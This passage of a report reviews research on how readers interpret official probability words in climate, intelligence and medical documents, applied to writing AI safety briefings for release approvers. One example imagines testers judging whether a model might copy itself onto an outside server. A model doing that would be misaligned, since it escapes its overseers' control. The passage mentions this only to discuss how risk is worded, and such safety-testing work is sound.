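In the upper half of the scale, a reader can translate from American to IPCC usage by moving down one term. Anything an American analyst calls "likely" is at least "more likely than not" in IPCC usage, and anything "very likely" is at least "likely". This rule doesn't work in reverse, because the IPCC's "likely" could correspond to the American "likely", "very likely" or "almost certain".

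Misreadings are worse at the low end of the scale, which matters more to an approver. "Unlikely" means at least 20% for Kent and the American agencies, but the IPCC's range for the word starts at zero. An approver used to climate reports may read "unlikely" in an American-style briefing and assume that the probability could be close to zero, although the analyst meant at least 20%. An approver used to American-style briefings might block a release over a danger that an analyst using the IPCC scale put at 1%. Neither would have reason to suspect a mistake, because the word is familiar and both have seen an official definition of it. A briefing that borrows one of these vocabularies should at least name the scale next to its first rating.

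### From Moss and Schneider to the 2010 note

In the IPCC's first assessment, only the physical scientists of Working Group I used uncertainty language, and they kept close to the probability statements climate modelers already knew. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the history of the IPCC's terms, reports that Working Group II, which covers impacts, added its own confidence statements in the second assessment, and that the two groups had no common standard.

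In 2000, Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider proposed a common way to report uncertainty in the IPCC's Third Assessment Report. They wanted authors to report it more consistently and, as far as possible, in numbers, and they offered a numerical scale for confidence along with verbal ratings of evidence and agreement. Their paper was one of a set of four that also covered matters such as costs, and the accompanying user's guide told authors that its contents were "not binding in any way" (Tanaka, Markandya and colleagues, 2000, *Guidance Papers on the Cross Cutting Issues of the Third Assessment Report*). Working Group III, which covers ways of limiting climate change, did not take up the proposal, and chapter teams in the other two groups adapted it as they saw fit.

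In May 2004 the IPCC held a workshop for climate scientists, users of climate information, and researchers who study how to communicate it (IPCC, 2004). A four-page note followed in 2005, but it let each working group choose among several approaches. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council independently reviewed the IPCC's procedures and recommended that all three groups adopt Working Group III's method of rating the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues built their grid on those ratings.

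Moss and Schneider treated "confidence" as a degree of belief that authors could express as a number, but in the 2010 note it is not a probability. "High confidence" may therefore mean different things in reports written twenty years apart.

The 2010 note also responds to a serious omission. The fourth assessment noted that it had left out rapid ice flow for lack of agreement on how fast polar ice sheets might break up. A planner who allows for the top of the projected range of sea-level rise builds very different levees from one who plans for the middle. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore urge authors to describe unlikely outcomes with large consequences, using numbers where possible and words otherwise.

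That advice answers only part of the criticism in *Uncertainty*, which is that rating every key finding leads authors to leave out knowledge they cannot rate, such as small-scale anthropological studies and Indigenous knowledge. In a safety briefing, authors are likely to leave out a danger that nobody has yet designed a test for. An author who follows the IPCC's rules can still include it by reporting limited evidence and explaining the concern.

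### Systematic reviews and the seventh assessment

The sixth assessment also used the 2010 note, with small elaborations. Janzwood pointed out in *Confident, likely, or both* that the IPCC had not updated the framework, although critics complained that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remained unclear.

The most developed proposal for change comes from Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note, in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*. They argue that the framework is hard to apply, so confidence statements often rest on expert judgment that nobody else could reproduce. They propose tying the statements to systematic reviews, in which researchers fix the question, the search and the criteria for including studies, then judge the quality of everything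 they find. Where no such review exists, they suggest intermediate steps. The proposal covers only quantitative studies of what policies achieved after governments adopted them, so it does not apply to most of the physical science.

An earlier paper by Miersch and Minx, *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, draws on GRADE, a method from medicine for judging how much decision-makers can trust a body of evidence. Reviewers typically look for five weaknesses: risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates and selective publication by journals.

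Indirectness, the gap between what researchers studied and what the decision is about, matters most for AI safety tests, and the IPCC's grid has no separate place for it. Publication bias has a counterpart in these tests too, since a developer can choose which runs to mention. A developer has no large literature to review, but it could still decide before testing which runs count and then report all of them.

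The IPCC (2025) did not include uncertainty language among the twelve cross-cutting topics for planning its seventh assessment. A February 2026 workshop on assessment methods in Reading, England, aimed, among other things, to strengthen uncertainty assessments. Its background paper, the IPCC's *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems* (2026), still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. It describes GRADE as a complement to the note and suggests there is room for supplementary guidance on particular kinds of evidence. The paper expresses its contributors' views, which the IPCC has not endorsed.

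The 2010 note seems likely to be used for a third assessment, perhaps with additions. *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3* (Davies, 2026) reports that Working Group I authors met in Tanzania in November 2026 to work through expert comments on their first full draft, including more than 4,000 on a single chapter. A new scale at this stage would force them to revise ratings they have already written. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments have still not agreed when the reports will appear, and that their sixth attempt failed in October. The delay leaves time for new guidance but sets no deadline for it.

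The workshop paper is firmer about who may assign the ratings. It states that AI cannot, because confidence and likelihood terms require human judgment that combines the quality of the evidence, an understanding of mechanisms and expert knowledge that may not yet be published. It adds that general-purpose language models tend toward overconfidence. However, that finding concerns particular models and may not hold for newer ones, and a model could be given unpublished knowledge.

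The IPCC's interim rules for its special report on cities are based on the principle that authors are responsible for every word they deliver. Authors may therefore use AI to search or translate, with checks and documentation, but not to write assessment text or draw scientific conclusions. Every chapter team must also declare how it used AI. Better models would not weaken the argument for these rules, because a more accurate rating still needs an author who can explain and defend it.

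## Experiments on how the public reads official probability words

Kent's "poets" predicted that readers would interpret a sentence by its general drift, whatever an official chart said about its words. Psychologists have since tested this on climate reports, intelligence assessments and medicine leaflets. In a typical experiment, people read a sentence containing an official term and give the probability they think the writer meant. If their answers fall inside the official band, they have understood the term as intended.

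### Climate sentences with and without the ranges

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report to 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to give their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, then the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" each appeared in three sentences.

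One group saw the sentences alone. A second group also saw the IPCC's table of terms and could reopen it at any time with a button. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside the term in every sentence. One of them saw the IPCC's own range, and the other saw a narrower range within it, five or ten percentage points wide.

The first two groups read sentences that contained no numbers. Their median estimate was 86% for "very likely", which officially means more than 90%, and 33% for "very unlikely", which officially means less than 10%. Their median for "unlikely" was also 33%. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

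Having the table helped only a little. Excluding "more likely than not", which appeared once, 6% of the ranges volunteers gave without the table fell entirely within the official band, compared with 13.5% of those given with it. For "very unlikely", more than half of the ranges from volunteers with the table fell entirely outside the band.

Most errors were towards 50%. Part of the reason is that a reader can overestimate a 5% probability by 95 points but underestimate it by only five, so scattered errors raise the average. This can't fully explain the shift, because a few extreme answers barely change a median, and the median for "very unlikely" was more than three times the official maximum.

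Printing the range beside the word worked better. The share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%, and the medians moved closer to the extremes, to 90% for "very likely" and 17% for "very unlikely". The 17% was still above the printed range of less than 10%, and confusing wording may be part of the reason. To get enough examples of the low terms, the researchers rewrote four IPCC sentences, one of which then called it very unlikely that heat waves would not continue to become more frequent. A reader who loses track of the two negatives will give a high number. But the researchers found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives probably explain only part of the error.

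Readers noticed how precise the printed range was. Those who saw the narrow version of "very likely" gave ranges of their own about 11 points wide, while those who saw the IPCC's version gave ranges of 23 points. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggest printing a narrower range than the official one when the evidence supports it. For a 1.5% upper limit, the writer of a safety briefing could then write "very unlikely (less than 2%)".

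### Seventeen languages

The Illinois volunteers were a small group, and 60% were students. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a much larger study that Budescu and three colleagues published in 2014. The 2014 study collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, two for each of the same four terms, and again gave a best estimate with lower and upper bounds. Half the design followed the IPCC's practice of using words in the text with a separate table of their numerical ranges, while the other half printed the range beside each word.

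In every sample, readers took the terms to be closer to 50% than intended. With the table of definitions, 27% of estimates were consistent with the official bands, compared with 40% when the range was printed in the sentence. For "very unlikely", the share doubled from about 16% to 32%. Printing the ranges also made interpretations more similar across languages, which matters to institutions that translate their reports.

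The table had a weak effect partly because people rarely looked at it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) report in *Verbal probabilities* that people followed the link to it only about one time in eight.

Budescu also concludes that the IPCC should change its definitions to suit its readers. He and other colleagues used the numbers that American participants attached to the four terms in everyday use to work out the boundaries that would produce the most agreement. About 40% of Australian and British participants' answers were consistent with these boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's bands. The gain is about as large as the one from printing the range. However, Budescu considers the IPCC's band for "very unlikely" much too narrow for ordinary usage, so a band that fits ordinary usage would have to extend well above 10%. The term would then be easier to understand but less informative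 about a rare harm.

### Intelligence statements

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test on the American scale. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and showed them eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. One group saw only the words. A second could click through to the table in Directive 203, and a third could see the range by hovering over the word. The fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

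The main measure was the overlap between a reader's range and the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the directive's range is 5 to 20%, the two share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%. Average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the table, 40% with the mouse-over and 66% with brackets. These averages understate how well readers understood the terms, because the measure penalizes narrow ranges. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 88 to 92% scores only 27%, even though that range is inside the official 80 to 95%.

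The share of best estimates inside the official band is easier to interpret and allows a comparison with the climate studies. The table includes a US national survey by Budescu, Por and Broomell, published in 2012, with figures taken from Wintle and colleagues. The 2009 study pooled readers who had a table and readers who did not.

| Study | Scale | Words alone | Table available | Range beside the word |
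|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, 2009 | IPCC | 47% (pooled) | 47% (pooled) | 59% |
| US national survey, 2012 | IPCC | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| 17-language study, 2014 | IPCC | not tested | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues, 2019 | American | 59% | 64% | 82% |

Readers' interpretations matched the American scale much more often than the IPCC's, even when they saw no numbers. The American bands are closer to ordinary usage at the extremes. The typical Illinois reader took "very likely" to mean 86%, which falls inside the American band but below the IPCC's. Some readers may also have missed that the IPCC's ranges are nested. The participants differed too, so the gap can't be attributed to the scales alone.

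Fewer than half of the people who could open the table or the mouse-over range did so. Those who opened the table did so for about two in eight statements. Their overlap was only 44%, so better reminders would probably not raise overlap to the level reached with brackets.

The low-probability terms were the hardest to interpret. Best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". More numerate readers gave estimates closer to the official ranges, though the correlation was modest (0.25).

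Wintle and colleagues printed a numerical range in brackets and then asked participants for a number, so participants could do well by copying what they had just read. The experiment shows that readers find and accept a range when it is in the sentence, but not that they then think of the event as a 10% risk rather than as something "very unlikely". Neither this experiment nor the climate studies included a group that read numbers without words, so none of them can show whether the word adds anything to the range.

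### "Common" and "rare" side effects

Research on medicines partly fills that gap and covers much smaller probabilities. A 1998 European Union guideline defined five terms for how often side effects occur. "Very common" means more than 10% of patients, "common" 1 to 10%, "uncommon" 0.1 to 1%, "rare" 0.01 to 0.1% and "very rare" less than 0.01%. Berry, Knapp and Raynor asked more than 750 people in four studies to estimate the chance of a side effect from either a term or a number. In *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002), they report that the terms led people to grossly overestimate the risk, and they advise against using them in leaflets until more research is done.

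Two years later the same researchers tested people who were taking the drugs they read about. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients*, recruited 120 heart patients on statins at two hospitals in Leeds. Some read that constipation was a "common" side effect, and others that it affected 2.5% of patients. Those who read "common" estimated the likelihood at 34.2% on average, and those who read 2.5% estimated it at 8.1%. For pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas, the average estimate was 18% among patients who read "rare" and 2.1% among those who read 0.04%.

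Patients' estimates of their risk of pancreatitis would average 18% if four in five answered 2.5% and the fifth answered 80%, so the average may not show what a typical patient expected. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies and found that individual readings of "rare" ranged from 0 to 80%, with a pooled average of 10%. An individual approver might also read the word as 80%, even though the average is much lower.

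The patients who saw numbers also overestimated the risk, by a factor of about fifty (2.1% against 0.04%). Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, combined ten randomized trials and found the same pattern. Only between 9 and 50% of participants who read numbers gave the correct probability. Participants who read words overestimated more, with average estimates about 35 percentage points higher for "common" side effects and about 10 points higher for "rare" ones. Those who read numbers were also more satisfied with the information and more willing to take the medicine.

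Some of this error has a different cause from the pull towards 50%. In everyday speech, "common" doesn't mean 1 to 10%. Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), in *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets*, found that 45% of 1,003 English adults thought a "common" side effect would be likely or very likely to affect them. A better word would help. There may be no better word for "rare", though, because Büchter and colleagues cite a study in which patients took "almost never" to mean 9.9%. Institutions can't rely on ordinary language to describe a risk of one in 10,000.

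European regulators later adopted the words-plus-numbers format, so leaflets now print the term with its frequency. A trial with 339 participants suggests that this didn't solve the problem. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* that participants who saw both the term and the number gave higher estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug than participants who saw the number alone. Four of the differences were statistically significant. Peter Knapp, who led the trial, said in a University of York announcement that it was well designed but was a single study of one medicine with participants recruited online.

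The climate and intelligence experiments show that a range improves on a word, while the drug trial suggests that a word can distort how people read a number. These findings are compatible. "Likely" roughly fits its official range, so the range makes a roughly correct impression more precise. "Common (up to 1 in 10)" pairs a small number with a word that suggests a large one, and some readers go by the word. A briefing should therefore put a term next to a number only when the term suggests something close to it. For very small risks, the number alone may be safer. Most patients would apparently accept that, since a majority preferred numbers, either alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed.

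### Seriousness, direction and base rates

Even readers who know the official definition of a probability word may interpret it differently depending on how serious the outcome is. In the studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, people took "rare" to mean about 14% for a mild side effect and 10% for a severe one. For "common", the figures were 50.5% and 43%. The differences are small, and earlier experiments by Harris and Corner found the opposite, with readers assigning higher probabilities to severe outcomes. Both reactions make sense, because readers may lower their estimate if they assume that authors exaggerate the chance of a disaster to be heard, or raise it if they assume that authors would not mention a disaster unless it were a real prospect.

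Budescu and colleagues cite work by Patt and Schrag showing that writers and readers interpret probability words differently, and that both groups' interpretations vary with the severity of the event. Patt and Schrag suspected that the public underestimates the IPCC's probabilities as a result. Someone writing a briefing on a catastrophic but improbable harm can't correct for this by choosing a stronger or weaker word, because nobody can predict whether a given approver will overestimate or underestimate the probability. The writer can at least keep probability and severity separate by giving the probability as a number and describing the damage in another sentence.

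Two phrases can convey similar probabilities but direct readers' attention to different outcomes. "There is a small possibility of flooding" makes people think of reasons why a flood might happen, while "flooding is unlikely" makes them think of reasons why it might not. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues tested this in eight experiments with 4,150 participants, reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one experiment, British adults put "unlikely" at 24% on average and "a small possibility" at 19%. Asked to complete a sentence about flooding with a reason, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason against the flood, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility".

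The participants also looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and chose a value to complete the forecast. Of those who read "unlikely", 60% chose a value that none of the climate models had produced, compared with 11% of those who read "a small possibility". More of them also thought that a scientist who called an outcome "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues.

Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier computer-game study in which players who read that a landslide was "unlikely" were less likely to evacuate than players who read that it had "a small probability" of occurring. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. Readers may therefore take "unlikely" as advice not to worry.

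The American and IPCC scales describe almost everything below an even chance with negative terms such as "unlikely" and "improbable", which is a serious problem for rare catastrophes. An approver who reads that a model is "unlikely" to copy itself onto an outside server may start thinking of reasons why it won't, or imagine a more extreme event than the one the testers had in mind. Kent's remedy for dismissive-sounding terms was to add words, but a number is shorter. When Juanchich and colleagues gave a probability of 10–33% without a verbal label, readers concentrated on the possibility that the event would happen, as they did with "a small probability". The choice of phrase didn't change how worried readers felt about climate change in that experiment, so directing their attention to a possibility doesn't always make them more concerned about it.

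Base rates, or how often such events happen in general, also affect how people read probability words. If one forecaster calls snow "likely" in Toronto in January and another calls it "likely" in Rome, many people will be more confident of snow in Toronto, though the forecasters may mean the same probability. In the 2009 climate study, volunteers gave "likely" a higher probability when it described a recent change in extreme hot and cold temperatures than when it described how much melting Arctic ice had contributed to a rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the vagueness of "most extreme" temperatures, but base rates may also have contributed, since people hear about heat waves far more often than about ancient ice sheets.

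Adjusting an estimate for the base rate is a mistake if the author has already done so. Suppose a kind of failure occurs in 1% of systems, and worrying test results lead an author to raise the estimate for one system to 10%. An approver who thinks "these things hardly ever happen" and averages 10% and 1% gets 5.5%, which counts the rarity of the failure twice because the author's estimate already accounted for it.

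An unprecedented catastrophe has no record from which to take a base rate, so readers supply their own. "Very unlikely" may mean never to someone who regards the idea as science fiction and read as a warning to someone who has worried about it for years. Climate research offers some evidence of this. Wintle and colleagues report that, in Budescu's later studies, people's readings of IPCC terms varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Their own study, which used intelligence statements, found no similar effect of political orientation on participants' best estimates, perhaps because few participants had strong opinions about the events described.

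### How far these readers resemble an approver

No one in these experiments had to make an approval decision. Most participants were students or members of the public who read isolated sentences and entered a number. Even Büchter and colleagues' evidence on willingness to take a medicine consists of answers on a six-point scale, and in all but one of their trials the medicine was hypothetical. Yang and colleagues searched the literature on regulated medicine information up to July 2026 and found only one randomized study that measured more than stated beliefs. It recorded the symptoms people reported after taking a placebo.

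Approvers could read these terms more accurately than the volunteers in these experiments, because they see the same terms month after month, read them alongside the evidence, and are probably more numerate. But an approver who wants to meet a launch date has a reason to read "unlikely" generously that the volunteers didn't have. Experiments with isolated sentences can't measure either effect.

The experiments also don't let readers ask the author what a term means, which is the simplest way to correct a misreading and is how the State Department official asked Kent about "serious possibility". Most readers of an official term don't suspect a misunderstanding, and Budescu and colleagues call the result an "illusion of communication".

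## Experiments with analysts, officials and scientists

Most volunteers in the climate and medicine experiments had little reason to know an official scale, but intelligence analysts, military officers and climate scientists encounter probability terms at work. If practice eliminated misreading, they would agree closely with one another and with their institutions' published definitions.

### What intelligence personnel understood

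In 1951, Kent's board found that its members disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964) reported how 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers interpreted such phrases. The analysts worked at the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department, and the policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Analysts gave each of 41 expressions a probability in steps of ten percentage points or marked it "not applicable". Policy officers answered a shorter questionnaire. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers lay within ten points of the most common one. Sixteen of the 41 expressions met this threshold.

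| Expression | Most common answer (analysts / policy officers) | Share within 10 points of it (analysts / policy officers) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% / 90% | 99% / 94% |
| Highly likely | 90% / 80% | 80% / 81% |
| Probably | 75% / 70% | 90% / 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% / 20% | 80% / 79% |
| Possibly | 50% / 50% | 53% / 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% / 70% | 49% / 55% |

The analysts' answers for "serious possibility" had two peaks and ran from about 25 to 95%, as wide a spread as Kent had found among his board members. The 50% for "possibly" is partly an artifact, because Wark recorded the midpoint when someone marked a range. If a reader followed Kent's rule and took the word to cover 10 to 90%, the answer was recorded as 50%.

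In Wark's tables, the policy officers' most common answer was five or ten points lower than the analysts' for five expressions, all of them strong ones such as "undoubtedly" and "highly likely". For most of the others, the two groups' most common answers were the same. These results support a weaker claim than Wark's conclusion that policy officers consistently gave lower figures than analysts.

Some of the 1964 meanings match the modern American scale in Directive 203, and others do not. The consensus range for "likely" was 60 to 80%, which falls within the directive's 55 to 80%. The consensus range for "unlikely" was 10 to 30%, while the directive's is 20 to 45%. An analyst who follows the directive and calls a 40% danger "unlikely" would have misled most of Wark's respondents.

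Agreement was often poor when Wark put the phrases back into sentences from real reports. For a sentence stating that comments "suggest" that changes "may well" be smaller than a speech "might indicate", only 43% of analysts came within ten points of the most common answer. Agreement was also poor on words of quantity. When asked what fraction a "significant" portion was, 34% rejected the question, and the most common answer among the rest was 20 to 50%. Wark ran the survey informally and could not rule out that supervisors or conversations between colleagues had influenced the answers. He also thought that people who disliked numerical definitions had probably not bothered to reply, which would make the agreement look better than it was.

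*If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (Mauboussin and Mauboussin, 2018) describes a well-known later exercise, which it credits to Kent. About two dozen NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports put numbers on the probability words in a set of sentences. They agreed on some words and differed widely on others. The group was too small to show how common each reading is, but Mauboussin and Mauboussin found a similar pattern in a larger group outside intelligence and science, so the officers' experience doesn't seem to have given them a shared vocabulary.

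Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, none of whom were reading in their first language. Each saw a chart linking 12 people to an insurgent group and judged how likely each person was to be a member. In one version, the links were labeled with English probability terms, mostly from the official British scale. In the others, the links varied in darkness or thickness, without explanation. Participants disagreed with one another about the terms as much as about the unexplained lines. They also gave different answers when the same term appeared twice in one chart, and their interpretations only partly matched the official scales. The terms conveyed the intended probability better than line thickness did, but not better than darkness.

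### A vocabulary built from usage

If professionals don't absorb an institution's definitions, the institution could change them to match how professionals use the phrases. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tried this with 34 Canadian analysts on a training course. The analysts rated how well each percentage from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10, could replace each of eight phrases. The averaged ratings give each phrase a curve that peaks where the phrase fits best. Ho and colleagues put the boundary between two phrases where the phrases' curves cross, because the next phrase fits better beyond that point.

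They then tested the new ranges on 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the analysts' readings of the phrases fell inside the new ranges, compared with 53% for the American list and 56% for the list British Defence Intelligence used at the time. For most phrases, the British analysts' readings were closer to the American list than to their own country's. A simpler method, which used only each analyst's single best value for a phrase, produced ranges that captured 58% of the readings, little better than the official lists.

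The comparison is probably unfair to the American list. The Canadian analysts rated only multiples of ten, and the British did a similar task. The American ranges for "remote" (1 to 5%) and "almost certainly" (95 to 99%) contain no multiple of ten, so those terms had little chance of scoring well. When Ho and colleagues left out the outermost terms, the American list did about as well as the new one.

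Still, the analysts' own readings were strangest for the terms at the ends of the scale. The best-fitting value for "remote chance" averaged 23% among the Canadians and 17% among the British, compared with 19% and 18% for "very unlikely". A few very high answers must have raised the averages for "remote chance", because individual values had a standard deviation of about 31 points. But the Canadians' curves for the two phrases were so alike that Ho and colleagues treated them as synonyms, as they did "very likely" and "almost certainly". An approver cannot count on either "remote" or "very unlikely" to convey a one-in-a-hundred danger, even if the writer and the reader are both professionals.

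Basing a vocabulary on how people use the terms can produce odd ranges. Ho and colleagues made a second vocabulary, for four of the IPCC's terms, from the answers of members of the American public. The improvement in understanding that the earlier Budescu review reported comes from this work. In the version that performed better, "likely" runs from 40 to 75%, so an author could correctly call something "likely" that will probably not happen. This happens because the four terms have to cover the whole scale with no term for an even chance. Ho and colleagues accept that the ranges depend on which terms are on the list, and advise each field to derive its own.

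An AI developer could do this with little effort by asking the approvers who will read the briefings. Each approver would give 88 ratings, one for each pairing of eight phrases with 11 probabilities. The results would show how those approvers read the phrases, but a new board might read them differently.

### Professionals and confidence ratings

A confidence level is harder to interpret correctly than a likelihood term because it is not supposed to change the stated probability. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments. The first had 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and the second had 624.

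The sensible response to a 70% estimate given with low confidence is to allow for a wider range around 70%. Experts and nonexperts mostly changed the estimate itself, treating "low confidence" as a statement about how probable the event was. Separate ratings of probability and confidence are meant to prevent this confusion.

Experience did help people assign numbers to probability words consistently. Irwin and Mandel asked participants for a best estimate and for lower and upper bounds, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the expert analysts gave numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" that contradicted each other, compared with more than half of the nonexperts. Most participants in both groups thought numbers were more informative than words. Most nonexperts also preferred numbers, but the analysts were about equally split.

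IPCC authors also shift their probability estimates with the stated confidence level. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts working on IPCC reports in 2018. They paired "likely" and "very unlikely" with "high confidence" or "medium confidence", both alone and in IPCC sentences, and asked for the range of probabilities each pair conveyed. The table gives the share of answers that fell entirely within the official band.

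| Likelihood term | With high confidence | With medium confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

Under this strict test, 60 to 85% is a wrong reading of "likely", although the boundaries are fuzzy under the IPCC's guidance. The experts still did better than the 2009 Illinois volunteers, whose ranges fell entirely inside the band 13.5% of the time when they had the table. With "medium confidence", both ends of the experts' ranges moved towards 50%, whereas caution alone would have lowered only the bottom of the range for "likely".

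Under the 2010 guidance, "medium confidence" should not appear beside a likelihood term for an event, but IPCC reports contain such pairs. Kause and colleagues quote a finding that warming above 1.5°C in 2016–2035 was "very unlikely" with "medium confidence". When their survey described low evidence and low agreement, only 12% of respondents declined to give a confidence level, although the guidance calls for none in that case.

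Of the physical scientists, 87% said they knew the guidance well or very well, compared with 73% of earth scientists and 64% of social scientists and engineers. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed it always or very often, compared with about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered these questions, so their figures are rough. One respondent complained that social scientists struggled with "being shoehorned into current confidence language guidelines".

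Earth scientists interpreted the terms more accurately than social scientists did. Experts who identified with several disciplines did better than those who named only one. Of the 111 who named one discipline, 29% got none of the eight ranges right, compared with 8% of the 39 who named several. Kause and colleagues suggest training. They also note that many respondents may have been new to the IPCC, so the survey may understate how much experts learn from long service.

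### From reading to deciding

Misunderstanding a probability word may not change a reader's decision. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether the format of a probability changes support for a risky proposal. They recruited 407 national security officials from two US military education programs, mostly officers around the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, and 3,017 members of the public online.

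One group of 208 officials read three invented cases, about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Half saw the probabilities as words and half as percentages. In the middle version of the hostage case, analysts thought it "likely" (65%) that the hostages were in a certain compound and "very likely" (80%) that special forces could rescue them alive if they were there. There was an "even chance" (50%) of casualties among the soldiers, and civilian casualties were "unlikely" (35%). Participants rated their support for the raid, and for waiting to learn more, on seven-point scales.

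Across all three cases, percentages lowered these officials' support by a negligible 0.10 points. Only the middle version of the hostage case showed a significant difference, a fall of 0.92 points. One such result among nine versions could easily be chance, but the other 199 officials, who read only that version, also gave less support with numbers (an average of 4.52) than with words (5.33). The online participants' support fell by 0.98 points in that version and by 0.45 overall.

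Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the officials weighed the risks more carefully or distrusted decisions that rest on numbers. The verbal and numerical versions may also have conveyed different risks. The percentages came from dividing the scale into seven roughly equal steps, and readers do not divide it that way. Wark's respondents most often put "unlikely" at 20%, and the analysts whom Ho and colleagues studied averaged about 30%, both below the 35% that the numerical version gave for civilian casualties. In the numerical version, the chance of finding the hostages and getting them out is 65% × 80%, or 52%. Using the Canadian and British analysts' average readings of the corresponding words instead gives 57 to 62%. Some officials who read the verbal version may therefore have supported a raid that looked safer than the one the percentages described.

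On that explanation, the numbers corrected a misreading. It matters little to an approver whether a number works by prompting care or by removing a false impression, as long as the number is sound.

### Do numbers create false precision?

The usual objection to percentages is that they make a guess look like a measurement. Kent's "poets" made it, and the intelligence agencies held to the same view for decades. A 2015 Defense Intelligence Agency memorandum, which Friedman and colleagues quote, stated that the agency "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to convey likelihood. If the objection is right, it should show up in behavior, so they turned it into three predictions:

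- percentages make people more willing to act;
- percentages exaggerate whatever the estimate suggests, so that good prospects look better and bad ones worse;
- percentages make people less willing to wait for more information.

None of these held. Percentages did not reliably increase support in any of the three cases, even when the prospects were good. Among the 199 officials who read only the hostage case, average support for delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Participants who saw percentages reported slightly more confidence in their ability to weigh the uncertainty, but the difference was not statistically significant.

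Both versions of the hostage case, however, told participants that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information. A briefing that prints "1.5%" without such a warning could still mislead, especially since 1.5% looks more like a measurement than the round figures in the experiment. None of the main estimates in the hostage case came near the very small probabilities of a catastrophic-risk briefing, either. The evidence therefore favors giving numbers with a plain statement of where they come from.

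The objection is stronger for people who write estimates. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the 208 officials and 1,561 online participants 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Participants answered either in percentages or with one of seven terms. The researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same seven steps and calculated Brier scores, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if false). An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so lower scores are better.

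Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse on average than those who used words, and the online participants 11% worse. Participants who used percentages chose more extreme values. The officials' estimates were on average 26 points away from 50% with percentages and 19 points away with words, and the extra certainty was not justified.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the words are translated into numbers. Someone who chose "remote" may have meant 2%, but in the main analysis the term covered anything up to 14%. Under other translations, the officials' gap shrank to 6 or 8%. The gap also came largely from the weakest forecasters. Among participants who scored better than the median, format made no significant difference.

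Training may reduce this overconfidence. For *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 officials of NATO members and partner countries. The officials were heavily overconfident, and two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The training was tested on making estimates, so the result doesn't show that it would teach an approver to read "unlikely" as its author meant it. For a safety briefing, it would be easier to train the few people who write numerical estimates than everyone who reads verbal ones.

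### When analysts explain their confidence

Irwin and Mandel's participants misused one-word confidence ratings, but officials seem to do better when the briefing explains what the confidence refers to. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 professionals at the National War College three hypothetical decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and air travel restrictions after a reported terrorist plot.

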